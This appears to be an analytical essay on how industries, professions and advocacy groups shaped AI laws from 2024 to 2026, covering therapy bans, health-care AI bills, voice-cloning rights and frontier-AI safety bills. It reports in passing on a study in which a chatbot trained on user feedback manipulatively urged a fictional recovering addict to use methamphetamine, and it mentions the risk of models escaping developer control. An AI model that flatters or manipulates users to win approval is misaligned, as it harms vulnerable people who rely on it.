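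By the November election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Two Leading the Future committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which was the most the group spent on any competitive race. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". According to Stan, Fortune looked at the closest races and found that most Republicans backed by either network had lost. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

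The election results are weak evidence of whether political spending worked. Public First called them a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Democrats won control of Congress that day (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many Republicans in close races would have lost whoever had paid for their advertising. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats where its candidates would almost certainly have won anyway, so it could claim a high success rate even if its spending changed no results.

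Donors may have wanted influence in Congress rather than a different election result. A newly elected member may take a call from a group that helped her, even if she would have won without it. Members who opposed the group's policies may also remember what it spent against Bores. Either effect would appear in the laws that Congress passes or fails to pass over the next two years.

### Meetings and bills that leave no record

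Suppose a lobbyist has coffee with a senator's aide, who then abandons her plan for a bill on hiring software. The lobbyist's quarterly report would mention AI and give the client's total spending, but that total would be the same if the meeting had failed. No agency would open a docket, so there would be no comments to analyze. A journalist would learn about the meeting only if someone talked. The aide might describe it in an anonymous interview, but she might believe that she had changed her mind on the merits.

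In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes keeping an issue from coming up for a decision, as well as winning the decision when it does. Wei and colleagues cite this article when they define agenda-setting, the channel their interviewees named most often. Agenda-setting is also the hardest channel to document, because it produces no bill, vote or rule when it succeeds.

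Lobbyists sometimes claim this kind of success. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (2024) describes lobbyists briefing lawmakers and their staff with slides and short papers. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC that the campaign had worked, citing the lack of movement on legislation to regulate AI. Public Citizen likewise says that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But Congress passes only a small share of bills on any subject, and lobbyists have an incentive to appear effective to their clients. Lobbying also tends to increase when lawmakers threaten to act, so a rise in lobbying can be a response to proposed laws as well as a reason they fail.

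Industry does not always get what it wants. Blocking state AI rules was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), yet the Senate removed a preemption provision, as Stan recounts in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). The outcome was visible because the provision was in writing and senators had to decide whether to keep it. Researchers who study only such public fights will probably underestimate industry's power, since companies lose more often when an issue has drawn attention.

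Wei and colleagues report, citing press accounts, that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the comments that Tran and colleagues studied may not match what companies ask for privately. For example, a company could call for a safety rule in its comment and request exemptions in a private meeting. Officials' calendars, successive drafts of a bill and internal company emails would help reveal such differences, but outsiders usually need a freedom of information request, a leak or a lawsuit to get them.

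Bills that no one wrote are harder still to study. The independent survey of harms, which is also needed to test Olson's theory, would let researchers check which harms lawmakers had tried to address. They could compare it with the bills related to AI that members of the current Congress have introduced, of which there are at least 99. For each harm that no bill addressed, they would still have to find out whether a company had talked someone out of writing one, existing law already covered the harm, or nobody in Congress had heard of it.

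## Laws sought by professions and established industries

Campaigns for a law are usually better documented than campaigns against one. In California, for example, the legislative staff's analysis of each bill names its sponsor, quotes letters from both sides and describes the evidence. Social workers, doctors, nurses and record companies have sought laws on AI, and we can compare the harms they described with the rules they got.

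### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect on August 1, 2025. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and write up notes, but they can't let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

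The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) campaigned for the state's law prohibiting AI therapy. NASW-IL (2025) called the law "a win for our profession, for our clients" and thanked the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state's medical society for their support. The announcement from the state agency that licenses therapists, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers as a benefit alongside protecting patients.

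NASW-IL's statement describes two cases of harm without naming a source for either. In one, a chatbot told a user to commit suicide. In the other, a chatbot told a journalist that it was acceptable to use methamphetamine before driving a cab. The second case closely resembles an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in which a chatbot urged a fictional taxi driver recovering from addiction to take the drug. The researchers had trained the chatbot to win approval from simulated users. If the story came from this experiment, it is a good reason to worry about how companies train chatbots, but it didn't happen to a patient or a journalist.

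The law also protects therapists from human competitors, so a campaign about chatbots helped strengthen the profession's claim against unlicensed people. NASW-IL told its members that people who avoid protected titles such as "counselor" still can't offer therapy without a license, and that a therapist who loses a license can't keep practicing under another title. The people excluded may include competent practitioners who charge less, as well as dangerous ones.

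The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. According to levon003's *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, spiritual chatbots therefore remain legal, and companies could relabel some therapy products as self-help. The first point is doubtful, because the act defines religious counseling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people who have had mental health problems. The second seems right, since the Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company behind one app, Earkick, had started calling it a chatbot for self-care. The AP also reported that the company behind another app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT aren't marketed as therapists, so people in distress could go on using them.

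These exemptions don't match the risk, since bad advice does the same damage whatever the product is called. But they avoid opposition from churches and support groups, and a broader ban might have violated constitutional protections for speech and religion. The act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on therapists' use of AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the act would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators presumably didn't intend. The medical society may have asked for physicians to be left out, but there is no explanation in the act or from NASW-IL.

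### What trials and tests had found

Research on chatbot therapy was mixed when Illinois acted. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51 percent on average in the Therabot group, considerably more than in the waiting-list group. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and some of its authors had developed the chatbot. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times out of concern for a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written.

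Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They found that chatbots expressed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters, some chatbots listed bridges. The researchers chose such prompts because they were hard, so their results, like the Center for Countering Digital Hate's, don't show how often real users get dangerous answers.

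The two studies are compatible, because a chatbot that clinicians have tested and are monitoring may help people even though an untested one may miss an obvious sign of danger. This would support a rule requiring companies to test their products and have clinicians monitor them. The Illinois law instead bans a product like Therabot, even when a licensed therapist supervises it, because it talks to clients. Supporters can reply that the state had no means of checking each new product and that a simple ban is easier to enforce.

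Neither study establishes what happens to people who can't get a therapist. NASW-IL calls the idea that AI could make up for the shortage of therapists "a dangerous myth", but it gives no evidence about people who go without care. OpenAI later estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, and its figures indicate that many people in distress were turning to a general-purpose chatbot, which the ban largely doesn't cover.

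In 2026 California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Researchers could now compare Illinois with similar states that have no ban to learn whether people who lost access to a therapy app found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or got no help.

### Doctors for one bill and against another

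Health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment. A refusal can harm the patient, and it also takes up the doctor's time and reduces their income. In 2024 the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, which limits how insurers use AI in these decisions. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, named it the Physicians Make Decisions Act.

The staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), cites two pieces of evidence that algorithms were wrongly denying care: a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off payment for elderly patients' rehabilitation, and a letter in which members of Congress urged federal officials to monitor such tools more closely. The analysis gives no count of wrongful denials. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law shields from most state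 rules, so SB 1120 would probably not have protected them.

Before SB 1120, California already allowed only a physician or another competent professional to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary. The bill repeated this rule for cases involving AI and added that the software must consider each patient's history, not discriminate and be open to inspection. It requires a human to decide on denials, delays and changes to treatment, but an algorithm can still approve a request by itself. This suits doctors, who want their requests approved. It also makes sense for patients, because a wrongful denial is usually worse for them than an unneeded approval. However, people who pay premiums bear the cost of unnecessary treatment.

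Three insurers' associations objected to wording that would have required the reviewer to work in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor. They called the requirement unnecessary and expensive, and the text printed in the analysis doesn't include it. The analysis quotes their letter at length, but its register of opponents reads "None on file". Senator Josh Becker's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act* had also announced that the bill had no opposition. Anyone who studies lobbying by counting names on such registers would have missed the insurers. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, and it became law that year.

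In 2025 the medical association also co-sponsored, with a health workers' union, a bill to stop AI from posing as a licensed clinician, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Targets Misleading AI Used in Healthcare*. A year later the medical association opposed AB 1979, another bill by the same legislator, Mia Bonta. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices.

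The April draft of AB 1979 would have barred them from using AI to "replace the use of professional judgment" in assessing patients, teaching them about their illness or handing them over to another clinician. The medical association objected that this would ban useful tools even under a physician's direct supervision, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). It gave early warnings of a patient's decline and summaries of complicated records as examples. Several other organizations also took different positions on the two bills:

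| Organization | SB 1120 (AI used by insurers) | AB 1979 (AI used by hospitals and doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| California Medical Association | Sponsor | Opposed in April, off the list by July |
| California Hospital Association | Supported | Opposed unless amended, later neutral |
| California Dental Association | Supported | Opposed |
| California Association of Health Plans | Opposed unless amended | Opposed, off the list by late August |
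| California Nurses Association | Not listed | Sponsor |

The doctors, dentists and hospitals supported limits on AI that insurers would use to refuse them payment, and resisted limits on AI they would use themselves. But the bills differed in ways that could justify the different positions. SB 1120 dealt with one kind of decision, which a clinician already had to make. The first version of AB 1979 covered much of a hospital's daily work, and Senate staff later agreed that its definition of a "clinical decision" was too broad. The medical association could consistently have held that doctors should decide both when to refuse treatment and which tools to use, though that principle also favors doctors in both cases.

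### What the nurses had seen and what they won

The main study cited for AB 1979 supports the bill only in part. In 2023 researchers asked clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing problems. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A well-designed AI model raised this to between 76 and 78 percent, but a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it to 62 percent. This shows that bad software can mislead trained people, but not how often hospitals use such software. It also undermines a remedy that relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Bonta acknowledged that keeping a human involved is "not a panacea".

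Nurses had more direct evidence. They reported that AI-written handoff reports, which tell the next clinician about a patient, were sometimes wrong or incomplete, according to a Senate analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). But no one had counted the errors or compared them with errors in reports written by nurses. State licensing boards couldn't estimate what enforcement would cost because they had no data on how often AI violations occur.

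An earlier Assembly analysis, also reproduced by CalMatters, describes a sepsis warning tool that missed two-thirds of cases in a 2021 study. The analysis doesn't name the tool's maker, Epic, which opposed the bill. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the California Hospital Association replied that AI saves lives. It could have cited *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Deterioration* (2020), a study by Escobar, Liu and colleagues of a warning system in Kaiser's hospitals. Patients who triggered an alert were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days where the system was in use. Kaiser employed several of the researchers and opposed AB 1979. But specially trained nurses reviewed the system's alerts, so its success also supports the nurses' view that AI works best with a nurse involved.

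Legislators weakened the bill step by step:

| Version | Main duty of hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
|---|---|
| April 9 | Don't use AI to replace professional judgment |
| Late April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on AI's output |
| July 2 | Take "reasonable steps" so that clinicians keep the ability to use their own judgment |
| September 30, as signed | The same duty, with appointments, payments and routine patient education excluded |

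The number of registered opponents fell from 28 in the Senate health committee's analysis to nine on August 20. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the final version. The April draft had also named criminal penalties for hospitals and clinics and treated violations as unfair competition. The signed text, printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), omits both and mentions only action by licensing boards and other enforcement agencies under their existing powers.

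The nurses kept two prohibitions that matter for their jobs. A hospital can't let AI independently do work that requires a license, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in doing such work. Without the second prohibition, a hospital could try to replace some nurses with cheaper aides who follow a machine's instructions. The ban would apply even if the aides and the machine made fewer mistakes than nurses do. Yandle would look for this kind of detail. Supporters can reply that a licensing board can discipline a nurse but not software.

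The union was open about its members' interest. Its president said employers want AI "to replace as many of us as possible to cut labor costs" (National Nurses United). Members were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI the week KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported on the bill.

The governor vetoed the nurses' other bill, AB 2575, on the day he signed AB 1979. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding AI. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), it would also have prevented a company that made or chose a faulty system from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overruled the system. That second provision fits the 2023 study better than anything in AB 1979, because it would have given companies a reason to find faults that clinicians are likely to miss. The head of the state's labor federation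 supported the bill partly on the ground that AI would "not replace our jobs", according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills, urge Gov. Newsom to sign*.

Yandle expected lasting laws to have both moral and commercial supporters. The nurses appealed to both patient safety and their members' interests in each campaign, but only one of the two bills was signed into law. Combining these appeals may help a bill pass, but it doesn't explain the different outcomes here.

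### Who can use a right to a voice

Record companies could point to a real harm when they sought the ELVIS Act. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released the song "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the singers Drake and The Weeknd. It drew a large audience before streaming services removed it. Tennessee's legislature passed the act unanimously in March 2024.

The act treats a person's voice as their property. It allows lawsuits against people who use someone's voice without permission, and against suppliers of software whose main purpose is to copy voices without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. This may help singers who can't afford lawyers, and also gives the companies that lobbied for the act a legal tool.

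The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right to control digital copies of one's voice and appearance. Heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years after the person's death if they continued to use it. OpenAI and YouTube joined the entertainment industry in supporting the bill, which would protect online services from liability if they promptly removed copies after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that services would remove lawful parody to be safe and that small services would struggle to pay for the required filtering. Stigler would have expected an established company to accept a rule that costs its smaller rivals relatively more, but YouTube also had reason to support a single national rule instead of many state rules.

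Both measures cover everyone, as the US Copyright Office recommended in its 2024 report on digital replicas, but a property right is worth most to people whose voices already earn money. If a record made with a clone of a singer's voice earns $1 million and a lawsuit costs $50,000, the singer has good reason to sue for the profits. If a scammer clones a schoolteacher's voice and tricks her mother out of $9,000, a lawsuit would cost more than the family lost, and they probably couldn't find the scammer. In Tennessee the right also ends ten years after death unless someone keeps using the person's identity commercially. Elvis Presley's estate can therefore keep the right for as long as it sells his image, but most families lose it after ten years.

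Working performers who aren't famous have some legal recourse. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo for selling copies of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims but let them continue under New York's existing law on the use of a person's name, picture or voice. Neither that law nor the ELVIS Act helps a singer who loses work to synthetic music that imitates no one in particular. Substitution of this kind accounts for much of CISAC's forecast.

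People whose names and faces have no commercial value did get a federal law against one kind of AI copy. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Online services must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her, campaigned for the law, and the first lady, Melania Trump, supported it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It passed without an established trade first losing money, although several technology companies supported it. Its remedy is also easier for ordinary people to use, because they can demand removal without hiring a lawyer or proving that their face has a market value.

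### Residents against data centers

Voters limited AI companies' building plans without a competing trade leading the campaign. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

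Olson's theory explains why people don't contribute to a shared cause, which would lead us to expect large groups of residents to lose to a few rich companies. It applies less to ballot measures because voting takes very little effort. A few determined neighbors still have to get a measure onto the ballot, but everyone else only has to mark it. Residents also know where the data center will be, whereas rejected job applicants may not know that software screened them, and they live too far apart to vote on one employer's software.

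The score of 40 to 1 exaggerates how unpopular data centers are. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win, and towns that welcome a data center may never hold one. Residents also have their own interests, such as lower bills and quiet streets, and a town that turns away a data center may send it to a poorer one. The residents' success shows that a rule on AI's harms can pass without a competing trade behind it. Voters may still have misjudged the pollution or the effect on bills, which depend on each project's power supply and contracts.

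### Whether professions see harms first

Professionals may report harms early because they work where the harms happen. Doctors submit the requests that insurers refuse, so they would probably notice a wave of automated denials before a regulator did. Nurses can compare a handoff report with the patient in front of them. Researchers at the University of Michigan revealed the poor performance of Epic's sepsis tool by checking it against their own hospital's patients.

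This explanation works less well for therapists. People usually talk to chatbots at home, and therapists hear about it only from those who later come to therapy. Someone whom a chatbot helped enough may never make an appointment, so therapists could report every case honestly and still overestimate the danger. They could also miss people who were badly harmed and never sought help.

Doctors and nurses disagreed about AB 1979 even though they often treat the same patients, so working close to the harm can't fully explain their positions. Doctors' practices would have had to comply with the bill, while nurses mostly use tools that their employers choose. The two professions may also see different faults, because a doctor who saves an hour with an AI summary may never learn that a nurse spent just as long correcting one.

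Abbott's theory predicts that professions will object most to AI in the work that defines them. The Illinois law fits this prediction, because it keeps therapeutic conversation for people and lets AI write notes. The nurses' complaints about handoff reports fit less well. These reports look like paperwork to an outsider, but nurses regard a handoff as part of caring for the patient. If almost any task can count as central after the fact, the theory can't be proved wrong.

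Hospitals' internal error reports would allow a fairer test. Reviewers could rate the seriousness of each fault without knowing who reported it, and researchers could then compare reports on AI tools that save nurses work with reports on tools that could replace nurses. If nurses reported equally serious faults equally often in both kinds of tool, they would probably be reporting what they saw. If they mostly reported faults in the tools that threatened their jobs, their interests would be affecting the record, and someone else would need to check the tools they like.

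## Laws on advanced AI shaped by AI companies and advocacy groups

Legislators who regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, mostly want to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened. They have no victims to hear from, no cases to count, and no equivalent of the nurses and doctors who could describe harms they had seen. They depend instead on the companies that build the models and on advocacy groups that worry about them. Both have helped write the laws, and enough of their letters are public that we can often see who asked for a change and whether they got it.

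### SB 1047 and what Anthropic asked for

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the March draft, opens with harms that people had already done with AI, including lost privacy, inequality and misinformation. The draft itself, written before the bill's first hearing, covered only weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, equally damaging crimes by an AI acting on its own, and "other comparably severe threats".

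Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, belongs to an organization that campaigns about the risk of human extinction and has received money from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sells AI safety tests. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company customers. The committee's staff wrote that labor organizations supported the bill, but the list of 41 supporters includes only one union, which represents iron workers, and consists mostly of AI safety groups and small technology firms. Nine business associations opposed the bill.

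Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was worried about a harm it said was already happening. Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power that AI start-ups need and could give some customers better prices than others. The March draft therefore required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices.

That July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill only if they changed it. In August, they made many of the changes it wanted, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, one of the sponsors' lawyers.

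| What Anthropic asked for | What the August text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish a planned state agency for frontier models | Abolished it, but moved its main powers to an existing agency |
| Punish companies before any harm only for dishonesty, a missing safety plan or imminent danger | Limited fines to actual harm or imminent risk, but still let the attorney general seek court orders |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a company's safety plan after a catastrophe | Did so |
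| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed it |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices | Removed it |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of comparable harms | Kept it |

Anthropic asked for the price rule to be removed, and Calvin attributes its removal to start-ups as well as larger companies. But the rule would have bound Amazon and Google, Anthropic's biggest investors. Anthropic argued that the rule had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes, which is true, and that it might have unintended effects on the market. Without the rule, the bill no longer dealt with any harm that its sponsors said was already happening.

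In August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote the same day to oppose the bill and call for federal rules instead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had already warned that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

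Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". None of Anthropic's changes addressed this objection. The company had wanted to let a state agency raise the size threshold, which would have left out even more models. Newsom may have had other reasons he didn't give.

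Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his account of the bill in a post answering a critic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei says he concluded early on that the bill would fail unless at least one large AI company was willing to stay neutral. He drafted alternative versions and tried to win over other companies, but they still found the amended bill too strict. He also says an investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. He thinks safety advocates asked for too much and helped create the alliance that fought regulation over the next two years.

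The letters show that Anthropic supported the bill's purpose while asking for weaker enforcement, but they don't prove that the original bill would have failed. The amended bill did not become law even with the concessions.

### From preventing harm to publishing plans

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

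SB 53 dropped SB 1047's legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, twice the sum in SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but the final text did not.

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had itself warned that if transparency were the only requirement, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further, because the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but a company can avoid the fine by writing an undemanding plan.

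Amodei says Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which Wiener's team used as one source. He says the bill's drafters then weakened it so that at least one other large AI company, which he doesn't name, would stay neutral. If Anthropic published its draft, others could check which of the provisions it wanted were dropped.

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents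 than SB 53 sets.

| Bill | Main duty | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as legislators passed it | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model |
| SB 53, as signed | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million |
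| RAISE Act, after the governor's amendments | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million |

In both states the legislature passed a duty to prevent harm and the governor would not accept it. Influence is hard to trace at this stage of lawmaking because a governor can negotiate in private, whereas committees publish lists of supporters and opponents. Hochul asked for the changes in New York, and they suited the industry, but we don't know whether she asked for them because of its lobbying.

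### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code over four drafts, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues cite the code as an example of capture, saying it was "diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional".

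The drafts partly support the claim that assessing discrimination became optional. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. By the third draft, it was on a list of additional risks to consider. The final code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers therefore have to consider discrimination, so "optional" is slightly too strong, but if they decide that the risk isn't systemic, the code requires little more.

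It is less clear who wanted this change. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that counted the European Commission's meetings on AI, complained that model developers had special workshops with the experts leading the work, while civil society groups had much less access. That access gave the companies an opportunity to influence the code. But the experts included researchers known for their concern about catastrophic risks, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and these researchers may have preferred the shorter list for their own reasons. Defenders of the code can point out that other European laws cover discrimination and privacy.

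Companies' later actions are better evidence of their preferences. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers risks such as bioweapons and loss of control, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code, so AI companies don't all prefer rules about catastrophe to other rules.

### A federal law that would override the states

AI companies have long complained that 50 states could write 50 different laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered rules on hiring software, cloned voices and catastrophes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was one of the laws at stake. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise, then abandoned it, saying it did not do enough to protect children and creators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision,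 so the music industry's law helped preserve other states' laws on different harms.

That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so the companies still needed Congress to override those laws. Birhane and colleagues' description of the order as "banning" state regulation overstates what it did.

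By 2026 the debate was over what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In July a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on frontier AI and require outside evaluation of the models. Senators were also negotiating but still disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

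On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would have preempted state rules on the gravest harms but kept state child-safety and civil-rights laws, which cover more familiar ones.

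Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026) made the harshest comparison between it and the FRONTIER Act, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department's view. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt its developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, another of SB 1047's sponsors, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so he thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were.

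Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better rules on companies' security and on AI that does AI research. But it never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for a safe model. In its 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had argued that detailed rules were premature but might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years". The omission is hard to reconcile with that argument, since the company was circulating the draft two years later.

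*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language, that the thresholds came directly from California law and might need another look, and that the power to stop a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward.

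In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. He said that the text on preemption was too broad, that Anthropic should not have made the document look like a complete bill, and that he had not read it. He still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that can block any model it likes doesn't have to be rigorous and may approve models too easily, whereas one that has to justify itself to a judge will do careful work. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and researchers could test it by comparing agencies that need a court's permission to act with agencies that don't, but Amodei gave no such evidence.

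Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself after the Trump administration had targeted it. But the older letters show that in July 2024, long before that conflict, Anthropic was already worried that a state agency might act on a "political agenda" and wanted penalties to come mostly after a disaster. Its position had been fairly consistent, though self-interest could explain that as well as principle could.

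Amodei's position on preemption is harder to explain as consistency. He says that Anthropic played a key role in passing the strongest state law in the country, in Illinois. According to Hashim, the draft would have overridden Illinois's SB 315, among other laws. Amodei now says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He said this in December, a week after publishing five principles for legislation, which include mandatory testing and audits. Democrats were then preparing to take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

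On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that needed no vote in Congress. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month after that deadline, so the companies signed before they knew exactly what the standards would require. The government secured these commitments faster than it could have passed a law, but the companies can abandon them without breaking the law. Opponents of legislation can also cite the accord as a reason for Congress to wait.

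### A child-safety deal in California

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on companion chatbots backed by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. Common Sense then proposed a state ballot measure with stricter rules for children's use of AI, and OpenAI filed a competing measure. In January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign.

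The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, stop advertising aimed at children and submit to independent safety audits. Other child-safety advocates objected that it gave families no new right to sue. OpenAI had an interest in that omission because parents were already suing it over a teenager's suicide. Common Sense also had reasons to compromise, since a ballot campaign against a rich company might have ended with no law. It had also been working with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024.

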